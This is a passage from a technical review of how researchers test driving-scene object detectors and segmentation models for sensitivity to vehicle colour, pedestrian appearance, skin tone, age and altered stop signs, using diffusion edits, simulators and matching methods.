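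The "real" pictures are partly artificial too, because the researchers pasted the cars together without the shadows and reflections between them. Most importantly, they varied only the position of one car, not its colour. The check supports using the synthetic scenes to rank detectors by how well they cope with hidden cars seen from the side. It does not show whether a detector that has trouble with a generated white sedan would also have trouble with a real one, or whether it relies on the same parts of the picture for both.

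### Newer detectors

All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have released several generations of detectors since. A limited search found no tests from 2025 or 2026 that isolate vehicle colour. The closest is in an appendix to *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how flashing emergency lights disturb driver-assistance cameras. Its researchers filmed cars of different colours for 30 seconds each, in the dark with the emergency lights on, and recorded the confidence of Faster R-CNN. The confidence fluctuated about 1.3 times a second for every colour. Because the test used an old detector and a strong light source at night, it does not show how a current detector responds to a brown or white car in daylight.

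## Recoloured objects in real photographs

Recolouring a car in an existing photograph avoids the random differences between scenes that added noise to BEV2EGO's comparison of colours. The annotators' labels also remain valid as long as the car's outline doesn't move.

The simplest way to turn a red car green is to shift the hue of its pixels in a photo editor, without a neural network. But black, grey and white paint has almost no hue to shift, and roughly 70% of the vehicles that Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled are one of those colours. To turn a white car brown, the tester has to darken the bodywork but not the windows, lights or number plate, and make the reflections suit the new paint. A diffusion model can do all this from a short text instruction, but it redraws the car in the process.

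Two linked benchmarks show how to control such edits and how they affect segmentation models. Neither benchmark tests object detectors.

### How a diffusion model recolours one object

The first benchmark, *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing*, appeared in 2024. Largely the same team extended it in 2026 in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, with a new editing pipeline called Gen4Seg. The 2026 paper opens with the example of a bus, which can come in many colours. Suppose a photograph shows a white bus and the tester wants a blue one.

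First, a vision-language model writes a short caption, such as "a white bus on the street", and a language model changes "white" to "blue". In one of the team's examples, the same method turns a white and red train into a white and blue one.

The pipeline then uses DDIM inversion, which runs the diffusion model's 50 steps backwards from the photograph, to find noise from which the model can regenerate nearly the same picture of the white bus when given the original caption. When given the edited caption instead, the model uses the same noise to generate a blue bus in a similar street.

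The original labels remain correct only if every outline stays where it was. The pipeline therefore generates the white bus and the blue bus in parallel and copies the white version's internal layout features to the blue one. It also feeds the annotators' segmentation map to a ControlNet to keep the shapes in place.

The word "blue" should affect only the bus. At each point in the picture, the model divides its attention among the words of the caption, and "blue" can receive some of it on the road or a neighbouring car. Gen4Seg takes the average share of attention that "blue" receives inside the mask of the bus, subtracts it from 1 and squares the result. A share of 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.49, and a share of 0.8 gives 0.04. The pipeline adjusts the half-finished picture to lower this penalty.

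After each step, the method also pastes the original image back everywhere outside the mask. The team had rejected this kind of pasting in 2024 because it left flaws along the object's edge. In 2026 they combined it with the attention penalty, and the pasting contributed the most to preserving structure. Pasting alone cut their measure of structural change from 0.052 to 0.010, and the full method cut it to 0.005.

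The pasting happens in a compressed version of the image, where each cell represents 8 by 8 pixels. A decoder then redraws the whole picture, which can slightly change even pixels far from the bus, so the test still needs a null edit as its baseline.

### What the edits did to segmentation models

The 2024 benchmark edits the validation images of PASCAL VOC to give objects unusual attributes. Some objects are violet, pink or multicoloured, some are made of wood, stone, metal or paper, and some are dotted or striped. The benchmark also turns whole images into snow scenes, paintings or sketches. The team manually removed images with noticeable errors and tested ten models, one of them in two versions.

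Gen4Seg adds images from COCO and tests 13 models. A language model lists possible new colours or materials and the pipeline picks one at random, so many of the colours may be ordinary. For the appearance edits, Gen4Seg uses only images in which the largest object fills more than 20% of the frame. Manual filtering left 805 images from VOC and 2,879 from COCO. Gen4Seg also shrinks and moves objects, inpainting the gap in the background, which gives a useful comparison with the appearance edits.

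The score is mean IoU (mIoU), the IoU between the pixels the model assigns to a class and those the annotators assign to it, averaged over classes. The table shows the average fall in mIoU, in points.

| Change | 2024 benchmark (VOC) | Gen4Seg (VOC) | Gen4Seg (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (null edit) | – | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Colour | 8.3 to 12.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Material | 18.7 to 31.2 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
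| Pattern | 8.0 to 9.0 | – | – |
| Weather | 8.1 (snow) | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Style | 7.3 (painting), 56.5 (sketch) | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Smaller object | – | 1.5 to 3.1 | 1.8 to 3.5 |
| Moved object | – | 1.8 to 3.3 | 1.2 to 2.0 |

The drops for colour, material, pattern, weather and style are relative to scores on the reconstructed images, which average 86.2 in the 2024 benchmark, 83.2 in Gen4Seg on VOC and 43.9 on COCO. The drops for size and position are relative to scores on the original photographs for the edited object only, with baselines of 72.8 and 23.6.

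Recolouring objects lowered scores by 8 to 12 points in the 2024 paper but by less than 3 in the 2026 paper. The unusual colours used in 2024 probably explain part of the difference, because violet, pink and multicoloured objects are further from anything in the training data than a blue train. But the team also improved the editor and added a stricter filter between the two versions, so poorer edits may have caused some of the 2024 drop. Neither paper separates these causes. The 2026 figure is the better guide for a car in an ordinary colour.

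Regenerating the VOC images without any change lowered the score by 1.2 points, and changing the colour lowered it by a further 2.7. The editing tool alone therefore had almost half as much effect as the new colour on VOC, and about a third as much on COCO. The team describe the effect of this null edit as negligible next to the attribute changes, which is fair for material on VOC but not for colour.

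The team also conclude that all the models are more vulnerable to material than to any other change in appearance. On COCO, though, weather and style edits both lower performance more than material edits do. The correct label is also doubtful for many material edits. Sample prompts turn an airplane on the ground into a wooden model and a cat into a wooden sculpture, and a detector that doesn't label the sculpture as a cat has arguably made no mistake. Paper buses matter little for testing driving detectors, so the colour and pattern results are more relevant.

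At the stronger of the two settings, shrinking or moving an object reduced detection performance about as much as recolouring it, or slightly more. This agrees with the SCROD examples, in which a small change in size or angle corrected an error as well as recolouring did. The comparison is rough because the shrinking and moving edits have no null edit of their own, and the measured drops include any damage from the inpainted background.

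Gen4Seg also tests colour and size changes together. Average mIoU was around 80 after a change of colour, around 70 after a change of size and about 60 after both. If the combined edit is scored in the same way as the size edit, recolouring lowers mIoU by about 10 points on a shrunken object and by less than 3 on a large one. Colour could then matter more for distant cars than the main results suggest. This is only weak evidence, because either of the two edits could also damage the picture.

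### Newer models and sturdier training

The two benchmarks give conflicting results on whether newer models cope better with recoloured objects. Over all the edits in the 2024 benchmark, Mask2Former, a transformer-based model, kept 73% of its score, and OCRNet, an older convolutional network, kept 79%. The team concluded that newer architectures aren't necessarily more robust. In the 2026 benchmark, Mask2Former kept 89% on VOC and OCRNet 86%, and the team concluded that transformers are more robust to changes of appearance. Both benchmarks took their source photographs from the same dataset, but the ranking reversed with the choice of edits and the quality of the editor, so it is a weak basis for choosing a model.

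The results on training are more consistent. The team retrained Mask2Former with four standard data augmentation methods, which alter the training images to make a model more robust. One of them, which adds blur, fog and impulse noise, raised mIoU on the reconstructed VOC images from 87.5 to 91.2 but lowered it on the recoloured ones from 85.4 to 83.3, so the gap between them grew from about 2 points to 8. In the 2024 benchmark, the same kind of training lowered the score on violet objects from 80.1 to 73.3. Michaelis and colleagues had found that a detector trained on images with replaced textures performs better on images with noise and blur. That exact method wasn't among the four, but these results show that training a model to handle image corruption doesn't also prepare it for new colours.

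### What carries over to object detection

The same editing method can be used to test detectors. If the outline of a bus stays the same, so does its bounding box, so a tester can run a detector on the original and edited photographs without drawing new labels. Cityscapes already has a mask for each car, and a tool such as SAM can generate masks for datasets that only have boxes.

A fall of 2.7 points in a segmentation model's mIoU doesn't reliably indicate how much a detector's miss rate would change. Suppose that after the white bus is recoloured blue, a segmentation model labels a fifth of its pixels "train". The IoU for this bus falls from 1 to 0.8, which is a large drop in mIoU terms. A detector gives one class to the whole object, so it might still report "bus" with slightly lower confidence. But if the detector's confidence was already close to the threshold, it may miss the blue bus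 even when hardly any pixels would change label in a segmentation map.

The images are also unlike those from a car's camera. An image in nuImages measures 1,600 by 900 pixels, so an object that fills 20% of it covers 288,000 pixels. A car that size in the image is right in front of the camera. The smallest vehicles in the colour count by Fernández Llorca and colleagues have boxes of 8,000 pixels, which fill about 0.6% of the image. Colour probably matters least for large objects, because their shape, wheels and windows are clearly visible.

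The benchmarks also leave out most people. Diffusion models often distort faces, so the team manually excluded images of people and animals facing the camera. A test of how clothing affects pedestrian detection therefore needs a different source of images.

### How often edits fail

Before filtering, many edits don't show what the tester asked for. Gen4Seg checked this with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text. With the full method, 74% of the edits to single objects matched the new description better than the old one, compared with 59% without the masks and other controls. CLIP makes mistakes, so the true share could be higher or lower. Some edits also change more than one attribute. Changing an object's material to wood can also make it brown, which mixes the effects of material and colour.

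For vehicles, the best guide to how often recolouring succeeds is the 43% acceptance rate in *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios*. The paper used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model from Google, to edit photographs from police cameras in Brazil. Two annotators independently judged whether each vehicle looked realistic and had the intended colour, whether the picture still looked like surveillance footage, and whether the edit had left visible traces. An image passed only if both annotators accepted it.

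The same annotators accepted 68% of the vehicle pictures that another model had generated entirely from text. Editing real photographs was harder, possibly because the originals include blurred and badly lit scenes. Beige was a particular problem because it often shifted towards white, silver, grey or brown. The accepted set contains 886 red vehicles, 237 brown ones and 123 beige ones, but the researchers don't list how many edits they requested in each colour, so these counts can't be converted into success rates.

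That study used the edited images only to train a network that classifies vehicle colours, and ran all its tests on real photographs. A strict filter does little harm in training, but it can distort the results when testing a detector, because the photographs that are hard to edit may also be hard for the detector. The invented figures below show how.

| Scene | Edits made | Edits accepted | Brown cars missed |
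|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 600 | 360 | 2% |
| Dusk or blur | 400 | 80 | 15% |

Across all 1,000 edits, the detector would miss 12 cars in daylight and 60 in poor light, a miss rate of 7.2%. Among the 440 accepted edits, it misses about 7 in daylight and 12 in poor light, a rate of 4.4%. Filtering the edits therefore lowers the measured miss rate by more than a third, even though the annotators never saw the detector's output. The tester can correct for this by recording the conditions in every photograph and weighting the results back to the original mix, here 60% daylight and 40% poor light. This works only if the accepted poor-light scenes resemble the rejected ones. Accepting worse edits would not solve the problem, because badly edited cars cause misses of their own.

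A filter in Gen4Seg carries a more direct risk. After discarding poor images, the pipeline runs a segmentation model called UperNet on each remaining edited image and measures the loss at each pixel, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. It drops a pixel from the evaluation as abnormal if its loss is more than twice or less than half the average for that class on real images. For example, if the average loss for cars is 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 74%, the filter drops every car pixel that UperNet gives less than a 55% probability of being a car.

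Some of those pixels are garbled and should be removed. But if brown paint causes UperNet and the tested model to make the same errors, the filter removes errors that the benchmark is meant to count. The team know that useful edits also raise the loss, and they chose the factor of two to avoid removing too much. The filter also drops the easiest pixels, so its net effect on the score is hard to predict. A safer check would use only the picture and its outlines, not a vision model's performance on it.

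### Automatic checks for street scenes

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow. In *HorizonWeaver*, Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) automated most of this checking for driving scenes. To train an image editor, they built a large set of edited street images from nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Boreas, a Canadian dataset of repeated drives along one route. Their pipeline changes a single object by cutting out its box, sharpening the cut-out with a super-resolution model and editing it with Qwen-Image-Edit. It then shrinks the result and blends it back into the street image.

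A vision-language model first rejects images with obvious flaws, such as bent shapes or inconsistent light. For an edited vehicle, the model then identifies which way it is facing, and the pipeline discards the image if the answer doesn't fit the intended edit and the surroundings. For a pedestrian, the model instead assesses whether an enlarged cut-out looks realistic.

Traffic lights get the strictest checks, because edits may change only their colour. The vision-language model must recognise a plausible traffic light and name the intended colour. The pipeline then converts the original and edited images to line drawings with a Canny edge detector and compares them by structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images are. It rejects the edit if the lines have changed too much.

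A recolouring test for cars needs almost the same checks as one for traffic lights. The vehicle check alone would accept a car that came out black instead of brown, as long as it faced the right way. It could also miss a change in the car's outline, which the comparison of edges is likely to catch. The blending step is worth checking too, because it uses Poisson blending, which hides the seam by adjusting the pasted colours to the surroundings and can tint the new paint.

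An edit's score also depends heavily on which part of the image the tester measures. Soroco and colleagues used DINO, a network that measures visual similarity, to compare edited pictures with reference pictures, with a score of 1 meaning identical. On street scenes from a dataset they had not used for training, their editor scored 0.93 over the whole image but 0.66 in the area around the edited object. An older editor, UltraEdit, scored 0.90 and 0.48. A local edit leaves most of the picture unchanged, so the whole-image score is high even if the object itself is badly edited.

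In the paper's driving test, Soroco and colleagues added images with edited weather to a quarter of nuScenes and trained a model to map the road from above. Its mean IoU on real scenes rose from 0.19 to 0.25, which suggests that the weather edits are realistic enough to learn from. But this test doesn't measure object detection either, and it doesn't involve the recoloured vehicles.

### Distant cars

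For one part of their dataset, Soroco and colleagues left out objects more than 50 metres away unless they filled a significant part of the image. A car on a fast road has to detect vehicles at this distance, where they take up little of the image. For a camera with a focal length of about 1,270 pixels, roughly that of the front camera in nuScenes, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high appears about 46 pixels wide and 38 high at 50 metres. That is 0.12% of the frame, or about six by five cells in the compressed image that a model like Stable Diffusion edits.

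*DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten instruction-based image editors on 1,889 tasks with small objects, most of which cover less than 1% of the image. Each edit received one rating for following the instruction and one for leaving the rest of the image unchanged. For colour changes, the two ratings averaged 67.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, 62.2 for Bagel-Think, 44.5 for Qwen-Edit and 24.3 for MagicBrush, the weakest. The ratings are graded, so these scores are not the percentage of edits that succeeded.

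Only edits that change the wrong object get the worst grade for carrying out an instruction. In one example, the instruction was to change a small green scarf, but Gemini 3 Pro changed an object in the foreground. The same mistake in a street scene would recolour the nearest car instead of the distant one. The tester would then record that the detector found the distant car both times and conclude that colour has no effect on the detector, which may be less robust than it looks.

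Hong and colleagues made the correct reference images for their benchmark by editing a cut-out around the object. A tight cut-out of a tiny object gives the editor too little context, so they widened it more for smaller objects. Their expansion ratio is 6.0 for objects whose shorter side is 32 pixels or less and falls linearly to 0.3 at 256 pixels. The car at 50 metres would get a ratio of 5.8, and one 200 pixels high would get 1.7. Existing detectors often failed to locate the small objects, so people had to draw the boxes. Driving datasets already include boxes, so this approach is easier to use with them.

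Small edits are also hard to check automatically. Hong and colleagues found that even GPT-4.1's and Gemini 3 Pro's direct ratings of edited images agreed poorly with human ratings. Agreement improved when the models were given cut-outs of the target or tools to find it. An automatic check of recoloured cars should therefore use an enlarged cut-out of each car, and a person should verify separate samples of its decisions for near and distant cars.

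### Choosing which features to vary

The benchmarks above apply a fixed list of changes, but a street scene can vary in far more ways than anyone can test. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses the failures from one round of testing to choose the edits for the next. The tester starts with a requirement and a tree of features that should not affect it. In the driving example, the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The tree has branches for the type and colour of the vehicle in front, which divide into values such as truck or blue. This example tests a driving decision rather than the boxes of an object detector.

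SEFAR begins with photographs on which the system meets the requirement. In the first round, a diffusion model replaces the vehicle in front, and this can change several features at once. The framework collects the images on which the system now fails, and a visual question-answering model searches them for common features. The next round changes only the vehicle's colour in some images and only its type in others.

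Changes to blue, green and teal consistently led to failures. Teal wasn't in the original tree and was added through the analysis of the failed images. A fixed list of eleven colours like the one in BEV2EGO would have missed it, although blue and green were close enough to teal to raise suspicion. Among vehicle types, a change to a truck was the most common feature of the failed images.

The result is a good list of colours to investigate, but it can't replace a paired test. SEFAR starts only from images on which the system succeeds, so it can find objects lost after an edit but not objects gained. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 cars, it would count the 40 cars lost after the change to brown and leave out the 15 gained. Null edits would also produce failures, 20 in that example. The search also tries many features and follows up the ones with the most failures, and some of those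 features will rank high by chance. To measure the effect of teal, a tester would have to recolour a new set of photographs, including some on which the system fails before any edit, and run null edits on the same set.

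## Simulated pedestrians: separating appearance from distance and occlusion

A driving simulator is an alternative to editing photographs of pedestrians with diffusion models, which tend to distort faces. The simulator draws each person from a 3D model and records how far away they are and how much of them the camera can see. These records are useful because pedestrians who look different often differ in other ways too. If a detector misses more people in dark clothes, the cause may be the clothes, or it may be that those people are farther away or partly hidden by parked cars.

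### How distance can pass for an effect of clothing

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 800 pedestrians, half in dark clothes and half in light ones. Suppose also that the detector misses 4% of people within 20 metres and 24% of people farther away, whatever they wear, and that most of the people in dark clothes happen to be far away.

| | Dark clothes | Missed | Light clothes | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
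| Near | 100 | 4 | 300 | 12 |
| Far | 300 | 72 | 100 | 24 |
| All | 400 | 76 (19%) | 400 | 36 (9%) |

The miss rate is 10 points higher for dark clothes, although clothing has no effect. Distance is a confounder here, a factor related to both the clothing and the misses. A larger sample would not remove the gap. A significance test would correctly show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it can't separate the effect of clothing from the effect of distance.

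Matching can separate the effect of clothing from the effect of distance. The tester pairs each person in dark clothes with someone in light clothes at the same distance. The 300 distant people in dark clothes have to share 100 partners, so each partner counts three times. The matched light group then has 76 misses (4 nearby and 72 distant), the same as the dark group, so the gap is zero. If the detector instead missed 30% of the distant people in dark clothes, the gap would be 14.5 percentage points before matching and 4.5 after, and distance would not explain those 4.5 points.

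Several confounders can also act together. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of location, contrast and occlusion, which can jointly cause a low score that someone testing a single feature would attribute to that feature. Grouping pedestrians that match on every confounder soon becomes unworkable, because dividing distance, visibility and size into ten bands each already makes 1,000 groups, many of them empty. A practical alternative is to compare each pedestrian with the most similar one available.

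### Matching pedestrians in CARLA

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, separated the effects of pedestrians' appearance from those of distance and occlusion, using images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained DeepLabv3+, a segmentation model rather than an object detector, on 7,394 images of one simulated town and computed its intersection over union (IoU) separately for each pedestrian.

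The resulting table lists 24,424 pedestrians. For each one, it gives the IoU, distance from the car, visibility (the share of the body that is unobstructed), number of pixels, position and area of the bounding box, and an identifier for the 3D model, which the researchers call an asset. Assets 4, 8, 24 and 26 had the highest average IoU, and assets 9 and 23 had the lowest, with averages 0.16 to 0.20 lower.

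To find out whether asset 9 is itself hard to segment, the method compares pedestrians that have this asset with pedestrians that have a strong one, such as asset 4. It first rescales every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1, so that metres and pixels are comparable. For each pedestrian in the smaller group, it then finds the closest match in the larger group, using Euclidean distance across five features: distance from the car, visibility, pixel count, box area and the left edge of the box. The matching leaves out the asset identifier because that is the attribute under test.

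For example, two pedestrians might have rescaled distances of 0.30 and 0.36 and visibilities of 0.90 and 0.80, and differ by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 on the other features. They are √(0.06² + 0.10² + 0.02² + 0.03² + 0.05²) = 0.13 apart. The method discards pairs more than 0.2 apart, so it keeps this one. If the second pedestrian's visibility were 0.65, the pair would be 0.26 apart and the method would discard it. The method then subtracts one IoU from the other in each remaining pair and averages the differences.

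Matching only helps if the chosen features affect the score. To check this, the researchers paired pedestrians from the whole table. With random pairs, the differences in IoU had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Matching on a single feature reduced this by up to 13%, and adding more features reduced it further, with diminishing returns. A rough calculation in the paper implies that the standard deviation was still about 0.3 with all five features. Most of the variation between individual pedestrians therefore comes from factors the five features don't record, perhaps pose or background.

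### One weakness that vanished and one that stayed

The table shows how far assets 9 and 23 fell short of each strong asset in average IoU, before and after matching.

| Compared with | Asset 9, before | Asset 9, after | Asset 23, before | Asset 23, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Asset 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Asset 24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
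| Asset 26 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Asset 9's average gap almost disappeared, falling from 0.17 to 0.01. Gannamaneni and colleagues call the remaining differences negligible, but that understates the difference from asset 8, where about a third of the gap remained. Asset 23's average gap grew from 0.19 to 0.23, so this pedestrian had done worse than the others despite appearing in slightly easier situations.

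The matching also suggests why asset 9 scored poorly. Asset 4 is strong overall, but its pedestrians average an IoU of only 0.41 in situations similar to those of asset 9 pedestrians, compared with 0.60 in the rest. Similarly, asset 9 pedestrians average 0.51 in situations similar to those of asset 8 pedestrians and 0.39 in the rest. More training images of asset 9 would probably help little, but more images of the difficult situations in which it typically appears might help.

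The researchers suggest that more training images might help with asset 23, which has only half as many examples as asset 26. But having few examples doesn't always produce a weakness. Asset 8 has far fewer than asset 9 and does much better. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021), in *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, had already found with CARLA data that uneven numbers of pedestrians did not lead directly to weak spots. The poor scores of white and black cars in BEV2EGO also suggest that weak spots don't simply follow from the number of examples.

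A gap that remains after matching still doesn't show which feature causes it, because each asset is a whole figure with its own build, hair, skin and clothes. To show that asset 23's jacket is the cause, a tester would need the same figure in another jacket.

The study also leaves out the most dangerous failures, because its table includes only pedestrians with an IoU above 0 and so omits anyone the model missed completely. An asset would score well even if the model missed half of its pedestrians, provided it outlined the rest well. The scores also come from the model's training images, and a figure that is easy to fit in training may still be hard to segment in a new street.

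The limit of 0.2 on matches is also fairly loose. If the scales run up to the study's cut-offs, a distance of 100 and a box area of 100,000 pixels, then people at 10 and 25 metres differ by only 0.15 in scaled distance. Their boxes might cover 5,000 and 800 pixels, which differ by only 0.04 when scaled. These two people could be matched even though one's box has about six times the area of the other's. The nearest match will usually be much closer, but a stricter limit would show whether the small gaps for asset 9 depend on poor matches.

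### What a simulator adds and what it lacks

An editing tool works from a photograph, which rarely comes with the distance to each person or the share of the body that is hidden. A simulator calculates both. It also labels each pixel with the object it belongs to, so no annotator has to outline the figures. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* took the boxes for its CARLA tests from these pixel labels rather than from the simulator's own box tool, which also draws boxes around people standing behind buildings.

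A simulator can also repeat a drive with one change, without redrawing the rest of the scene as a diffusion model does. Because rendering a new version of every scene takes a lot of resources, the matching study instead searched existing images for similar pedestrians. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* came closer to repeating the same drive. In each run, all pedestrians in the town were the same type and the weather stayed the same. The researchers fixed the random seeds for all cars and pedestrians, but slight differences between runs remained. A tester can measure these differences by running an unchanged scene twice, which is the simulator's equivalent of a null edit.

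Those runs tested DETR, an object detector, with ten pedestrian types and about 1,000 images per run. The researchers concluded that gender and skin tone made little difference and that the detector did worse on the small figures, which were children. Without fog, the largest gap in average recall was 9.5 points for body size and 4.7 for gender. Each gender and body size had only three figures, and each skin tone had only one, so one unusual figure could produce much of a gap. In fog at 75% intensity, the gap for body size narrowed to 3.2 points, possibly because the detector then did poorly on all the figures.

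Testers can also use the simulator to balance the test from the start. *RESFL* (2025) used 600 CARLA frames for each of 13 weather conditions, with 60 for each of ten skin tones. Equal numbers stop one group or weather condition from dominating the average, but they don't ensure that the groups stand at the same distances. The tester must also control where people stand or match them by distance afterwards.

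CARLA's main weakness for appearance tests is its limited range of pedestrian clothing. The version used in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* offered 50 pedestrian models that were hard to customise. The researchers could choose models in similar clothes, but they couldn't dress the same model in different outfits. They suggest studying clothing colour with better simulators.

Rendered light can also differ from real light. When the researchers added clouds, the sky darkened but the scene became brighter, which made the cloud setting less useful. A colour that stands out in such a scene might not stand out on a real overcast day. Reflective clothing is even harder to simulate, because its appearance depends on how the fabric reflects headlamp light.

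### Skin tone in real photographs

Researchers can't choose where people stand in real photographs, so they have to correct for position afterwards. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern made an early attempt in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). They labelled pedestrians in BDD100K as lighter- or darker-skinned and tested eight object detectors trained on COCO. At an IoU cut-off of 0.5, average precision was almost equal (92.0 for lighter skin and 91.4 for darker skin). At the stricter cut-off of 0.75, it was 67.1 for lighter skin and 55.9 for darker skin. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well, but their boxes fitted darker-skinned people less tightly.

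Wilson and colleagues checked whether occlusion or time of day accounted for the gap. Removing partly hidden people widened it from 11.2 to 12.5 points at the strict cut-off, so occlusion didn't explain it. In a second test, a detector trained on BDD100K had a similar gap by day. The gap reversed at night, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people. The whole test set contained just 100 darker-skinned people, and the researchers calculated that this small sample alone could put the group's average precision off by up to 17 points. The gap appeared in all eight detectors, but they were all tested on the same 100 people.

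Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, tested eight other detectors, four general ones and four designed for pedestrians. The paper has become known for the skin-tone gap in its first version, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, which press reports in 2023 put at about 7.5 percentage points. The current version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, no longer reports that gap. In it, the detectors miss a slightly higher share of light-skinned people (30.2%) than of dark-skinned people (29.7%), and the average difference of 0.44 points is not significant.

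The *Unveiling the Blind Spots* version already has the new figure. Its introduction still lists skin tone among the significant biases, just before giving the gap as 0.44 points. That listing seems to be left over from the earlier text. A new way of averaging the same results can't explain the change, because the largest gap to the disadvantage of dark-skinned people among the eight detectors is now 3.4 points, and no average of the eight could reach 7.5. Some of the underlying miss rates must have changed, but it's unclear from the new figures whether the cause was different models, different labels or a corrected calculation.

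The small average also hides differences between detectors. The four general detectors miss light-skinned people more often, by 2.5 points on average, and the difference is significant for three of them. The four pedestrian detectors miss dark-skinned people more often, by 1.6 points on average. But they also miss between 43% and 65% of the people with skin-tone labels, so their results are weak evidence about a detector that a car might use.

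The numbers of light- and dark-skinned people, 2,724 and 789, exactly match those in the training set that Wilson and colleagues labelled, so the two studies evidently share these labels. Their results also broadly agree. Li and colleagues count a person as found at an IoU above 0.5, close to the cut-off at which Wilson and colleagues found almost no gap in 2019. Neither study matched people by distance, though, so a small overall gap could hide a real effect of skin tone that a difference in distance offsets.

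### Children and the size of their boxes

The age gap in *Bias Behind the Wheel* is much larger. Averaged over the eight detectors, the miss rate is 43.9% for children and 23.8% for adults. Every detector does worse on children, and the difference is significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the best detectors in the test, misses 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults.

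Li and colleagues attribute this to size. Children's bounding boxes tend to be smaller, and so do those of the people the detectors miss. The CARLA tests with DETR support this explanation. When the researchers divided pedestrians into near and far by the size of their boxes, the gap in confidence between children and adults disappeared in the near group. There, they were in effect comparing children and adults who both looked large.

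The gap still matters for safety, because a child at 30 metres has a smaller box than an adult at that distance and the car has to stop for both. A safety test needs to keep this disadvantage in the result, which matching by distance does. Matching by box size removes it, which helps an engineer find out whether small boxes are the cause. The CARLA matching study matched on distance, pixel count and box area together, so its results would leave out part of the disadvantage of a naturally small figure. Similarly, a test of dark clothes shouldn't match people by their contrast with the background, because dark clothes could cause a miss by lowering that contrast.

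The choice of images may even make the gap between adults and children look too small. The researchers labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. With a focal length of about 1,270 pixels, a 1.75-metre adult is 50 pixels tall at 44 metres, while a 1.20-metre child must be within 30 metres to appear that tall. The test therefore leaves out children between 30 and 44 metres away but includes adults at those distances. If children otherwise stand in similar places, the ones in the test are closer on average, which should make them easier to detect.

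The dataset has 591 children and 19,524 adults, so the current version checks whether these unequal numbers explain the age gap. The researchers randomly reduced the adults to 80, 60, 40 and 20%, and the gap stayed almost the same, which rules out that explanation. The check doesn't control for size or distance, because a random fifth of the adults has roughly the same mix of sizes and distances as all of them. Selecting adults at distances similar to the children's would have done so.

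Small groups also make the results for rain hard to interpret. The average age gap is 21.3 points in dry weather and 21.6 in rain, but three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer have a statistically significant gap in rain. The current version suggests that rain may reduce bias. However, all the miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with a sample of only 20 children. With so few children, even a gap of 16 points can fail to reach significance.

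Another way to deal with size is to exclude small pedestrians, as *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) did when searching for weaknesses in pedestrian detectors trained on real driving images. It used CLIP to label attributes such as age and gender, which neither CLIP nor people could reliably judge for a pedestrian who covers only a few pixels. Size is also so closely tied to performance, through distance and occlusion, that it could hide other weaknesses. Excluding small pedestrians makes those weaknesses easier to find, but leaves any effect of clothing on the detection of many distant pedestrians unmeasured.

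## Stop signs and other objects stripped of their usual features

The tests with cars and pedestrians check whether an object's appearance makes a detector miss it. A detector can also fail in the opposite way, by reporting an object that has lost the features people recognise it by. A detector that reports a stop sign wherever there is a flat board on a pole will not miss a stop sign because its paint has changed, but it may also make the car brake for advertisements.

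### Blue, square and checkered stop signs

In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2023, published at CVPR 2024), Sato, Yue and colleagues used text-to-image models to test for this failure. They kept the words "stop sign" in each prompt but asked for something that contradicts them. Following research on human vision, they took shape, colour and texture as the features people rely on most, and split texture into text and pattern because the word STOP has its own meaning.

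The prompt "square stop sign" changes the sign's shape, and "blue stop sign" changes its colour. Other prompts put the word "hello" or a checkerboard pattern on the sign. Each of these four features can be changed or left as it is, which gives 16 combinations, and the researchers generated 50 images of each with DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF. They did the same for fire hydrants and horses, but without the text change. They picked these three classes because detectors found them more often than other generated objects in a first trial, so the detection rates may be higher than for a typical class.

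The generator produces a new scene for every prompt rather than editing an existing image. Nobody checked all the images against their prompts, so some "blue stop signs" may be partly red.

The researchers ran five detectors trained on COCO: YOLOv3, YOLOv5, DETR, Faster R-CNN and RTMDet. An image counted as a detection if the detector reported a stop sign anywhere in it with confidence of at least 0.5. The first three columns of figures show the five detectors' average detection rate, in per cent, and the fourth shows the unweighted mean of those three. The last column shows how many people said they saw the object in a small selection of the DeepFloyd IF images.

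| Object and change | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF | Mean | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, no change | 95 | 74 | 98 | 89 | 56 |
| Shape | 86 | 37 | 66 | 63 | 19 |
| Colour | 87 | 67 | 88 | 81 | 11 |
| Text | 82 | 68 | 88 | 79 | 7 |
| Pattern | 51 | 68 | 82 | 67 | 25 |
| All four | 6 | 28 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| Fire hydrant, no change | 86 | 82 | 96 | 88 | 57 |
| Shape | 14 | 12 | 52 | 26 | 1 |
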